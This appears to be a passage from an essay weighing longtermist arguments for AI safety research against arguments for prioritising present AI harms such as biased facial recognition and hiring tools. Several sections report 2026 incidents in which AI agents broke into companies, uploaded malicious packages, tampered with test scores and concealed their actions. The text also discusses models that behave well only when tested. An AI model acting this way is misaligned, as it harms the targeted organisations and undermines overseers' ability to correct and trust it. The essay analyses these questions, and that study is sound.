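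Bostrom replies that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, it isn't safe to go in, even if the cave is empty. He adds that experts make mistakes. When an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance of a serious error in the analysis is probably much higher, so most of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

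The reply works against anyone who treats the risk as zero, but it doesn't help much with the choice between projects A and B. That choice requires an estimate of what the work would achieve, which can also be wrong. Avoiding one possible danger is easy, but a researcher who tried to guard against every danger she couldn't rule out would run out of time. She still needs some reason to think that this danger is more likely than the others.

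### Pascal's mugging

An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but however small the probability you give to his story, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Fanaticism is their term for the willingness to give up a certain good for a minute chance of a sufficiently enormous one.

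The longtermist version of the argument is open to this objection. Bostrom notes that one might conclude that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than the certainty of saving a billion lives. In Greaves and MacAskill's calculations, a 0.01 per cent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way contributes at least 10³² expected lives, so many that one's beliefs about more ordinary futures barely affect the total. They use smaller estimates partly for this reason, and they acknowledge that their conclusion may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

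Counting only living people removes much of the problem, because it caps the stakes at 8 billion lives. Project B is then the worse choice once its effect falls below 1.25 in 100 million, however many people might someday live across the Milky Way.

A defender can also point out that a single researcher's chance of making the difference is minute because she is one of many, as it is for a voter or for someone who works on road safety. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 researchers together would reduce the probability of extinction by half a percentage point. Each one's average share is then one in two million, or an expected 4,000 lives saved. The mugger's promise, by contrast, would still be very unlikely to be kept however many people gave him their wallets.

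This is a fair answer if the joint effort would achieve about half a point. Researchers would still have to decide how to treat risk, because Project B will almost certainly save nobody. A researcher who prefers saving 100 lives for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone is rejecting the rule that only expected value matters, not making an arithmetic mistake.

### Thorstad's objections

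The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the longtermist calculations even while granting, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that people should maximise expected value. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he begins with Bostrom's reduction of one in 100 million, which applies to a period of a billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years under a constant risk, the risk in each century has to stay below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. A reduction that sounds tiny would therefore require almost perfect safety for longer than anyone alive can influence.

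He next argues that background risk matters, because people whom a safety project saves from AI may still die in a pandemic a century later. He reworks a published estimate that a 250-billion-dollar biosecurity programme would save a year of life for between 18 and 50 dollars. If the total risk of extinction from all causes is 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between 7,100 and 20,000 dollars, far above the roughly 100 dollars that the best health charities need.

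Thorstad also doubts that future populations will be as large as their resources allow. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Mathers (2025) summarises his reason, which is that birth rates fall below replacement as countries grow richer. Ryan Greenblatt replied there that the trend is unlikely to last, because people who want more children will have more descendants. He added that many people also hope to create vast numbers of digital minds.

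Thorstad's most surprising result is in *High risk, low reward*, and the mathematics is short. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in every century. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* plus the same prospects again, and the whole series adds up to *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent that is five centuries' worth, and at 0.1 per cent it is a thousand. Now suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is

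(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but it also shortens the future that prevention protects, and the two effects cancel out. If the project instead removes a fixed amount of risk, as project B does, its value is that amount times *v*/*r*, so pessimists should value it less than optimists do.

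With ten billion lives in each century and a risk of 20 per cent, project B's one in a million is worth 50,000 lives, compared with ten billion in Bostrom's billion-year future. Thorstad's model therefore removes the huge margin that made careful estimates seem unnecessary, but it doesn't refute the argument for project B, because 50,000 lives is still far more than project A's 100.

Longtermists can restore the margin if humanity is living through what they call the time of perils, a dangerous period that will be followed by lasting safety. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20 per cent per century until that period ends.

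| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing extreme risk has great value only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time.

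Thorstad examines several reasons to expect lasting safety, such as growing wisdom or wealth, and finds them weak. New technology created the present danger, and more technology will follow. But he explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, which matters a great deal here. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critical essay, says this omission puts "a big asterisk" on his argument.

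The same critic develops the point in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. People face the danger of nuclear war every year that the weapons exist. They may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligence only once, and a well-behaved superintelligence might then protect them from the rest. The critic puts the probability of some development securing humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, and with only 10¹⁴ lives at stake, project B is worth 5 million lives, a hundred times what it is worth under Thorstad's constant risk. When a reader asked why 5 per cent rather than 0.5 or 50, the critic called it a subjective judgement, so the disagreement is about another probability that nobody knows how to measure.

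### Whether more work would help

Greaves and MacAskill's best evidence that money can reduce an existential risk comes from asteroids. NASA began a survey in 1996, and by 2012 it had spent 71 million dollars and tracked over 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. Tracking an asteroid doesn't change its path, and anyone can check what the money achieved.

In the discussion under Mathers' post, a commenter named Trammell argued that Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid example had already answered a paper Thorstad wrote later, but did not claim to be defending longtermism itself. Karthik Tadepalli objected that longtermists don't treat asteroid monitoring as a high priority and prefer AI safety, where nobody can count the catastrophes that research has prevented. Another participant pointed out that longtermists also disagree about whether some kinds of AI work, such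 as accelerating research on supposedly safe systems, raise or lower the risk. If a project might do either, its expected benefit could be close to zero even when the stakes are enormous.

Cappelen and colleagues question whether alignment is a viable way for humanity to survive, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with ours. A more ordinary worry is that methods developed on today's models will fail on very different ones later. If so, researchers would have done better to wait.

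Greaves and MacAskill reply that uncertainty about what works is a reason to find out. Society could pay for research into which interventions are effective, or save the money until a good one appears. The objection succeeds completely only if every current option is useless and there is almost no hope of finding a better one, which seems unlikely. This reply answers the claim that nothing could help, but it is less useful to a researcher who has to choose a project this year, because it makes AI safety as a whole look promising without identifying which part of it is. She can at least ask what result would show that her method had failed, and whether any developer would use it if it worked.

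### Whether safety is still neglected

The third premise matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the most promising ideas. In the invented example with 10,000 researchers, the average share per researcher was 4,000 expected lives. With 100,000 researchers and the same total effect, the average would fall to 400. The next person to join would probably add less than the average, since others would already be doing the obvious work.

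Greaves and MacAskill based their claim that the field was extremely neglected on figures from 2020. Open Philanthropy was then the only major foundation that made these risks a key focus, and it spent under 30 million dollars a year on them. At that rate, it would have needed more than thirty years to spend the billion dollars in their calculation. The safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were also small. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered 20 million dollars in grants for AI safety, which Shulman and Thornley called a promising step.

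These sums were tiny, but they date from before most of the public alarm. Roytburg and Miller's count of conference papers is more recent, but their 6 per cent covers safety and ethics together and leaves out preprints. Nobody can infer from such figures that safety is neglected in 2026. Whether it is neglected also depends on what one counts. Companies have commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and much of that work is alignment by definition, even if none of it would restrain a system more capable than its makers.

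The value of one more safety researcher depends on how much useful work remains undone. People sometimes argue instead that safety must be neglected because companies spend so much more on capabilities. That comparison is relevant if new capabilities keep creating new safety problems, but it can mislead, because a field can be much smaller than another and still have too few good projects for its staff. Greaves and MacAskill concede that neglectedness is crucial to their argument for strong longtermism, and say they aren't sure the view would still hold if the world already spent 10 per cent of its income on the most valuable long-term projects.

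### From the problem to the person

Even if all four premises are true, they aren't enough to establish the conclusion about an individual. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe the standard case as one about a small set of risks and a small set of choices, and about the value of additional effort at present. That case doesn't imply that every AI researcher should change fields, since the value of each additional recruit would fall long before they had all moved.

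The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "able to help". A statistician who is excellent at finding bias in hiring tools might be mediocre at detecting deception in advanced models. She should compare what she would achieve in each job, and the average achievement in each field is a poor guide to that.

She may also have obligations that don't depend on the totals. Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism applies both to which results are best and to what people ought to do. Other philosophers think that people may give some priority to their own lives and projects, or that a duty to repair past injustice comes first. If she helped build a hiring tool that kept women out of work, she may owe it to those women to repair the harm, even though project B has the higher expected value.

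### What the events of 2026 change

The break-in at Hugging Face in July supports the first premise. Researchers who thought it was science fiction for AI agents to escape their developers' restrictions should now consider it more likely. The incident is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because people could still correct the systems afterwards.

The Hugging Face incident does not change the case for the second premise. No incident can settle whether it matters that future people get to exist, and the small, repairable damage in this one is weak evidence of how large or permanent a greater disaster would be.

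The alarm that followed probably weakens the third premise. Company heads, politicians and a state attorney general now take loss of control seriously, which should make it easier to raise money and recruit researchers. But warnings and lawsuits don't themselves produce research, so the field may stay short of people for some time.

The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Researchers now have a real case to study. But if a court accepts California's claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, then known precautions might have stopped the agents, and OpenAI needed to apply them more than it needed another discovery in alignment.

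## The argument for putting present harms first

People who want AI researchers to put present harms first usually give several reasons. They argue that researchers have documented present harms while extinction remains conjecture, and that these harms fall on people with little power, who never agreed to the risk. They add that a company should repair the damage its systems have done before it worries about what they might do, and that good rules for today's systems will also protect people from tomorrow's. Some also argue that the fear of extinction comes from a dubious ideology and suits the companies that spread it. A researcher can accept some of these reasons and reject others. For example, she might care a great deal about repairing past damage and still think that extinction is likely.

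The best-known critics also differ over how seriously to take extinction. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres oppose the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle almost any intellectual task. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises their paper of the same name. The title is their label for a family of ideas popular in Silicon Valley. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat both hopeful and fearful talk of superintelligence as hype for software that imitates human writing.

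Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues are less dismissive in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The four scientists, who work at Google and at universities in Montreal, think a rogue superintelligence could conceivably cause extinction. They consider this too unlikely to be a global priority but want some research on it to continue. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could contribute to catastrophes. They want societies to become better at absorbing shocks instead of planning mainly for a superintelligence that may never exist.

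### What counts as documented

Researchers have limited time, and it seems sensible to spend it on problems they know exist. They know that AI systems discriminate and that governments use them for surveillance, but not whether any AI system could cause human extinction. They should therefore work on discrimination and surveillance first.

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* shows how good the evidence of present harms can be. The study tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

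The companies could see exactly what to fix. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7 to 17 per cent, and Microsoft's from 21 to 1.5 per cent. The famous 34.7 per cent figure therefore describes IBM's software from 2017. Amazon's product, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender classification altogether.

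Errors in facial recognition software can do serious harm when police use it to identify suspects. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches, because the software had wrongly matched a security-camera image to his driving licence. They held him for about thirty hours. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. Nobody has a reliable count of arrests like his, partly because suspects often don't learn that the police used the software.

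Evidence about present harms has other gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, draws on news reports and so reflects what journalists covered. They add that research on the harms of social media is still inconclusive, though billions of people have used it for years. Some present harms are therefore much better documented than others.

Narayanan and Kapoor identify a different weakness in extinction scenarios. They classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that its true level may be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense.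 If an analyst gives it a 10 per cent chance over the next decade, no measurement can settle whether it will happen, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet.

This is a useful definition, but it doesn't support ignoring the risk. If research could show whether the danger is real, someone should do it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour more money for research on AI risks, though they want more of it to go to neglected questions, such as how criminals actually use AI.

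Richards and colleagues make the stronger claim that extinction is improbable. Species have driven others extinct by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment. The four scientists argue that AI can't do any of these on its own, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. Before a superintelligence could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

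An AI system could kill people even if it couldn't survive without them, however. Richards and colleagues themselves think a flawed and not very intelligent AI in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions. A more capable system might also persuade people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues answer that the best preparation is to teach people to resist the manipulation that AI already makes possible.

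Richards and colleagues also argue that anyone who truly believed in the danger would want to stop all AI research at once, which most AI researchers don't want. But a researcher might put the risk at 5 per cent and think the benefits justify it, or expect her rivals to carry on without her. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which governments spend little on because it is so unlikely. But NASA's asteroid survey was cheap and still worth doing, so the comparison supports a modest research programme, which is roughly what they want.

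### Whether researchers can wait for proof

The main objection to waiting for evidence is that proof that AI can cause extinction would come too late, whereas researchers can wait for proof that a hiring tool is biased and then press the company to change it. The checkpoints are the best answer to this objection, because people would only have to wait for a warning rather than for proof.

The answer works if the warning comes early enough. Suppose a safeguard takes eight years to develop and install. Researchers can safely work on something else if the warning will come ten years before the danger, but a warning three years before would be five years too late. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they probably differ from one danger to another. Automating the world's mines would take a long time and be hard to miss, but a model might learn during a single round of training to hide its aims,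 which are what people would need to notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They acknowledge that a deceptive system might behave well during tests, but they treat this as an engineering problem. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, though people can't do the same to a human liar, and they can use other AI systems to look for signs of deception.

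The intrusions of 2026 tested some of these claims. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) reports that, in addition to the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's agents had broken into four other companies and Meta's into one. OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry. Outside researchers say the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, but OpenAI calls their actions benign. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some tasks in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in were effectively impossible to complete as intended. Some agents tried to interfere with their scores, and others tried to conceal what they were doing.

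This weakens the argument from evidence. Safety researchers had predicted that capable agents would cheat, get around restrictions and hide what they had done, and agents have now done all of this. The break-ins are also present harms, so someone who gives priority to documented harms should also give priority to controlling AI agents.

These incidents are weaker evidence about extinction. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how many of the necessary steps have already happened, and the remaining ones may be the hardest. The physical checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe are still in place.

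The incident only partly supports the hope that people will notice bad behaviour in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expected testing to reveal such behaviour before it could do much damage, but here the damage happened during a test. People did discover the break-in, though the victim disclosed it before OpenAI did. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that more capable agents will require better ones.

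### Who bears the harm, and who agreed to it

Even if the evidence were equally good on both sides, present harms might deserve priority because of who suffers them. The companies that build AI and the organisations that buy it get most of the benefit, while the people harmed often can't refuse it, such as job applicants screened by software or pedestrians filmed by cameras. Texas Public Radio also lists exploited workers and the environmental damage from data centres among the ethics community's concerns. According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that this environmental damage and the unsafe output of large models both harm marginalised groups most.

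If society owes most to people who are badly off and who never agreed to a risk, researchers should help these people first. Roytburg and Miller use the term "deferred justice" for making fairness wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks. The wait could be endless, since each new generation of models brings new risks.

A catastrophe would harm the same people, however. Extinction would kill everyone, and in a lesser disaster the poor would probably suffer most, because people with savings and private doctors cope better when the power fails or a disease spreads. The invented projects used earlier show how much this matters. Project A certainly saves 100 lives, and project B lowers the probability that everyone dies by one in a million. Suppose that the 100 people all belong to the poorest tenth of humanity, and that the researcher cares about nobody else. That tenth is 800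 million people, so project B still saves 800 of them in expectation. The projects are equal when

800,000,000 × Δ*p* = 100, so Δ*p* = 1.25 in 10 million.

The threshold was 1.25 in 100 million when everyone counted equally, so even giving the poorest tenth absolute priority changes it only by a factor of ten. A change of that size could still decide some cases, because nobody can estimate the effect of safety research to within a factor of ten.

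Someone who cares about justice can reply that, whatever the totals, a company wrongs people when it profits from software that unfairly rejects them. Those people have a claim against the company that a potential victim of a future accident doesn't yet have. This is a good reply, but people haven't consented to extreme risks any more than to present harms. A farmer in Malawi has no more say over how OpenAI tests its agents than an applicant has over a hiring tool, so if it is wrong to impose risks on people without asking them, it is wrong in both cases.

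### Turning a demand for justice into a design

Someone who accepts all this may still not know what to build. Engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too general for them to work out what to change in a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

The hiring tool shows that the complaint has some basis. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 people suited to the job in the first and only 20 in the second, perhaps because past discrimination kept others from getting the training. The tool treats the groups alike in one respect, because in each it recommends 80 per cent of the suited applicants and 20 per cent of the unsuited ones.

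| | Suited applicants | Suited and recommended | Unsuited but recommended | Share of recommendations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Second group | 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |

Group membership doesn't change a suited applicant's chance of being recommended, or an unsuited applicant's. But a recommended applicant from the second group is much less likely to be suited than one from the first, and an employer who notices this may start to ignore recommendations for the second group. An engineer could make the recommendations equally reliable, but then suited or unsuited applicants would have different chances of being recommended depending on their group. She can't have both kinds of fairness unless the groups contain the same proportion of suited people or the tool makes no mistakes, so telling her to make the tool fair doesn't settle which kind to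 choose.

The demand can still be meaningful. The choice is about whose mistakes matter most. A legislature or court can make it, and an engineer can then carry it out. Many demands need no formula, such as a right to appeal to a person or a duty to publish error rates for each group. Buolamwini and Gebru's test was specific enough for three companies to improve their products. Alignment researchers have a similar difficulty, since nobody could work out from "do what the user intends" how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking a vase. The objection therefore works best against individual proposals. A researcher can ask who would act on her recommendation and how they would know whether they had succeeded.

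Gebru and Torres make a similar complaint about AGI. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no definite list of tasks, so nobody can design tests to establish what it is safe for. Jaiswal reports that they conclude researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. This is sound advice for new products, but it helps less with the general-purpose chatbots people already use, which somebody has to make safer even if building them was a mistake.

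### Repairing damage before preventing it

Critics argue that a company that has caused harm should make amends to its victims before it tries to protect anyone from a hypothetical future system, just as a driver who knocks down a cyclist should stop and help before she has her brakes checked. Gebru and Torres accuse AI companies of avoiding this duty. According to Jaiswal, they argue that comparing AI to a human being hides the people who built it, and that calling AGI a safety problem lets a company pose as humanity's guardian while it sells unsafe products.

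But which duty comes first depends on what can wait. If a driver's brakes have failed and a school crossing lies ahead, she has to deal with the brakes before making amends for harm she has already caused. A company can pay compensation a year late, with interest, but it can't bring anyone back to life. Making amends comes first only when the victims need help now or when the future danger is less urgent.

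In practice, the duty to repair past harm and the duty to prevent future harm rarely compete for the same people. If a court found OpenAI liable for Adam Raine's death, the company would need money and lawyers to compensate his parents, but it would not need to move any researchers off alignment. On this view, a company owes repair in addition to prevention. The argument is stronger in this form, but it no longer shows that researchers should prefer one field to the other.

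The argument from responsibility also applies mainly to the people who caused the damage. A university researcher who studies deception in language models didn't build the hiring tool, and she owes its victims no more than any other citizen does. A company that builds frontier AI is responsible for both the harm done by its last model and the danger from its next one, so it has a greater duty than others to address each.

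Repair also requires someone to show what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the accident to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. They contrast this with social media, where it is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm damaged someone's health. Expectations can change, however. In the early decades of the car, people didn't think manufacturers were responsible for safety. Researchers who develop ways to establish what a chatbot contributed to a death would help the victims more directly than those who only argue that somebody should be liable.

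### Rules that would help in either future

Some people would put present harms first even if they cared only about the future. They think the rules and institutions built against today's harms will also work against later ones. People can test these measures now, but they can't test a defence against a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Richards and colleagues give the example of training people to recognise AI-written scams, which would also make it harder for a more capable system to manipulate them.

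Narayanan and Kapoor develop this idea under the name of resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working. They recommend several kinds of "no regret" policy, which would help however AI develops:

- protecting the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy;
- building knowledge and skill through research on risks, transparency rules for developers, and more technical experts in government;
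- preparing for trouble with early warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on openly published models. Nonproliferation fails completely once someone gets around the restrictions. If a criminal uses AI to write a fraudulent email, the model can't distinguish his request from a marketer's, so restrictions on the model will either block honest users or let him through. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff protect people whichever model he uses.

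In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan support this with history. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their operating systems and repaired faults faster. The US government did try to restrict encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it, but eventually gave up. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of the internet were painful and that teenagers brought down major websites. They expect the transition to AI to be rough too, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences.

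The main difficulty, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, is that some measures help in one future and do harm in the other. They want more competition and more openly published models, so that no company has too much power and defenders everywhere have good tools. If an uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, the same policy makes it easier for someone to create one. Limits on publication might contain a superintelligence, but they would concentrate power in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise can remove this conflict. They recommend openness for now, with a readiness to change course.

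Another difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on the future resembling the past. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, replies that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Email filters worked because criminals improved about as fast as the people stopping them, but they may not work against systems that improve much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, according to the post, because strong defences matter even more if AI is abnormal.

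Resilience also demands a lot from government. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it needs many agencies to cooperate, and that the US federal government is bad at this. Issuing a single order to a few companies is much easier. If the defences have been planned but not built when a dangerous model appears, the restrictions Kapoor and Narayanan dislike may be the only option left.

None of this is an argument against rules for harms that are already happening. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. But just as safeguards against present harms can help with future ones, work on future risks can help with present harms. Richards and colleagues, for example, expect research on manipulative behaviour in advanced systems to bring benefits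 soon. This overlap is a reason to begin with work that serves both purposes, whichever community proposes it. Researchers still have to choose between projects that serve only one, such as compensating rejected applicants or detecting a model that behaves well only during tests.

### TESCREAL and the companies' interest in fear

Gebru and Torres ask why so many people set out to build AGI. Their answer is the TESCREAL bundle, seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalism here means a community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason. The last two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

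Jaiswal says that Gebru and Torres rely on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They argue that the TESCREAL bundle descends from eugenics through transhumanism, that its communities overlap, and that they share a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse. They also find the old prejudices of eugenics in it, including a fixation on IQ. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute, DAIR, says the result is systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power". Gebru and Torres grant that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views.

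The origin of an idea doesn't show that it is false. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and researchers now use both to measure discrimination. The case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on the bundle. The calculation with project B counted only people now alive, and someone can accept it without wanting to settle space or enhance people.

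Gebru and Torres can reply that a movement's origins help explain what it overlooks, and that the attitudes they describe still exist. This is reasonable, because if the people who decide what to fund judge others by IQ, outsiders have good reason to ask whose interests an "aligned" system will serve. But someone would still have to show how those attitudes affect particular systems, which a list of offensive remarks doesn't do.

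The writer Ozy Brennan raises another objection in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, which is that the label misleads when a critic assumes that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen, who thinks that anyone who delays it is letting sick children die. Such a broad label can still be useful, as "liberal democracy" would help a medieval peasant understand what Republicans and Democrats have in common. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within thirty years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy. This is largely right about extinction, but it leaves out Gebru and Torres' argument about power. They would presumably still object to a perfectly obedient AGI if a few companies controlled it.

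The charge that talk of extinction flatters companies doesn't depend on this history. A company that warns that its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Bender and Hanna group people who predict doom with people who predict paradise because both assume that the technology is nearly miraculous. According to The Standard, accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, commonly share Ng's view that the companies want to crush competitors. Richards and colleagues, by contrast, think that most researchers who raise the alarm sincerely want to reduce the risks.

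Companies may well benefit from such warnings, but that doesn't explain where the warnings came from, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were issuing them before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The warnings aren't always good for business either, as OpenAI found when California sued it over its agents' attacks. People who play down the risk of extinction also have interests. Huang sells the chips, and one of the four scientists behind *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is a vice president at Google. Researchers who dismissed every claim that suited somebody's employer would have few left to examine. They have better reason to insist that outsiders check what companies say about their own systems, as the investigators from METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face break-in.

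## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Critics of the safety community also claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms. Whether this is true doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Warnings about a real danger could still push biased hiring tools out of the news, and warnings about an imaginary one might make people more worried about everything AI does.

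The claim became common in 2023, after Hinton and others began to warn of catastrophe. That May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on today's problems. A month later *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and said that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors also thought this image let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

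In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He thinks the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss this one. That is a good reason to keep listening to the warnings, but giving a real danger the attention it deserves can still take attention from something else.

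Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" also implies that it matters less than present harms. A cook who leaves the soup to put out a fire has stopped paying attention to the soup, but most people wouldn't call her distracted. Critics therefore need to show that attention moved and that it moved to something less important. Surveys, newspapers and budgets can only show whether it moved, and the answer may differ between groups of people.

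| Whose attention | What would support the distraction claim |
|---|---|
| The public | People who read about extinction worry less about present harms than similar people who don't |
| Journalists | Coverage of present harms shrinks, or grows more slowly, when coverage of extinction rises |
| Lawmakers | Work on present harms stalls where extinction is a prominent issue and continues where it isn't |
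| Funders and researchers | Grants and people move to extreme risks from present harms, and not from other subjects |

Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction spread. The timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the release of ChatGPT could easily explain both.

### Public concern

The best evidence about the public comes from experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

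Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were based on real ones, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

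The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings, in scale points.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
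| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests that many will find a few effects by chance.

Reading about extinction made people take extinction somewhat more seriously. It didn't make them think AI was less capable of immediate harm, and may have made them think it was more capable. In every group of the June study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

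The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which very narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. If that effect is real, people who had just read about extinction thought bias or misinformation would matter less. The June study didn't reproduce it. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely under June's conditions. Those conditions were slightly different, since participants rated one statement of each kind in May and all of them in June. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than the one in their title.

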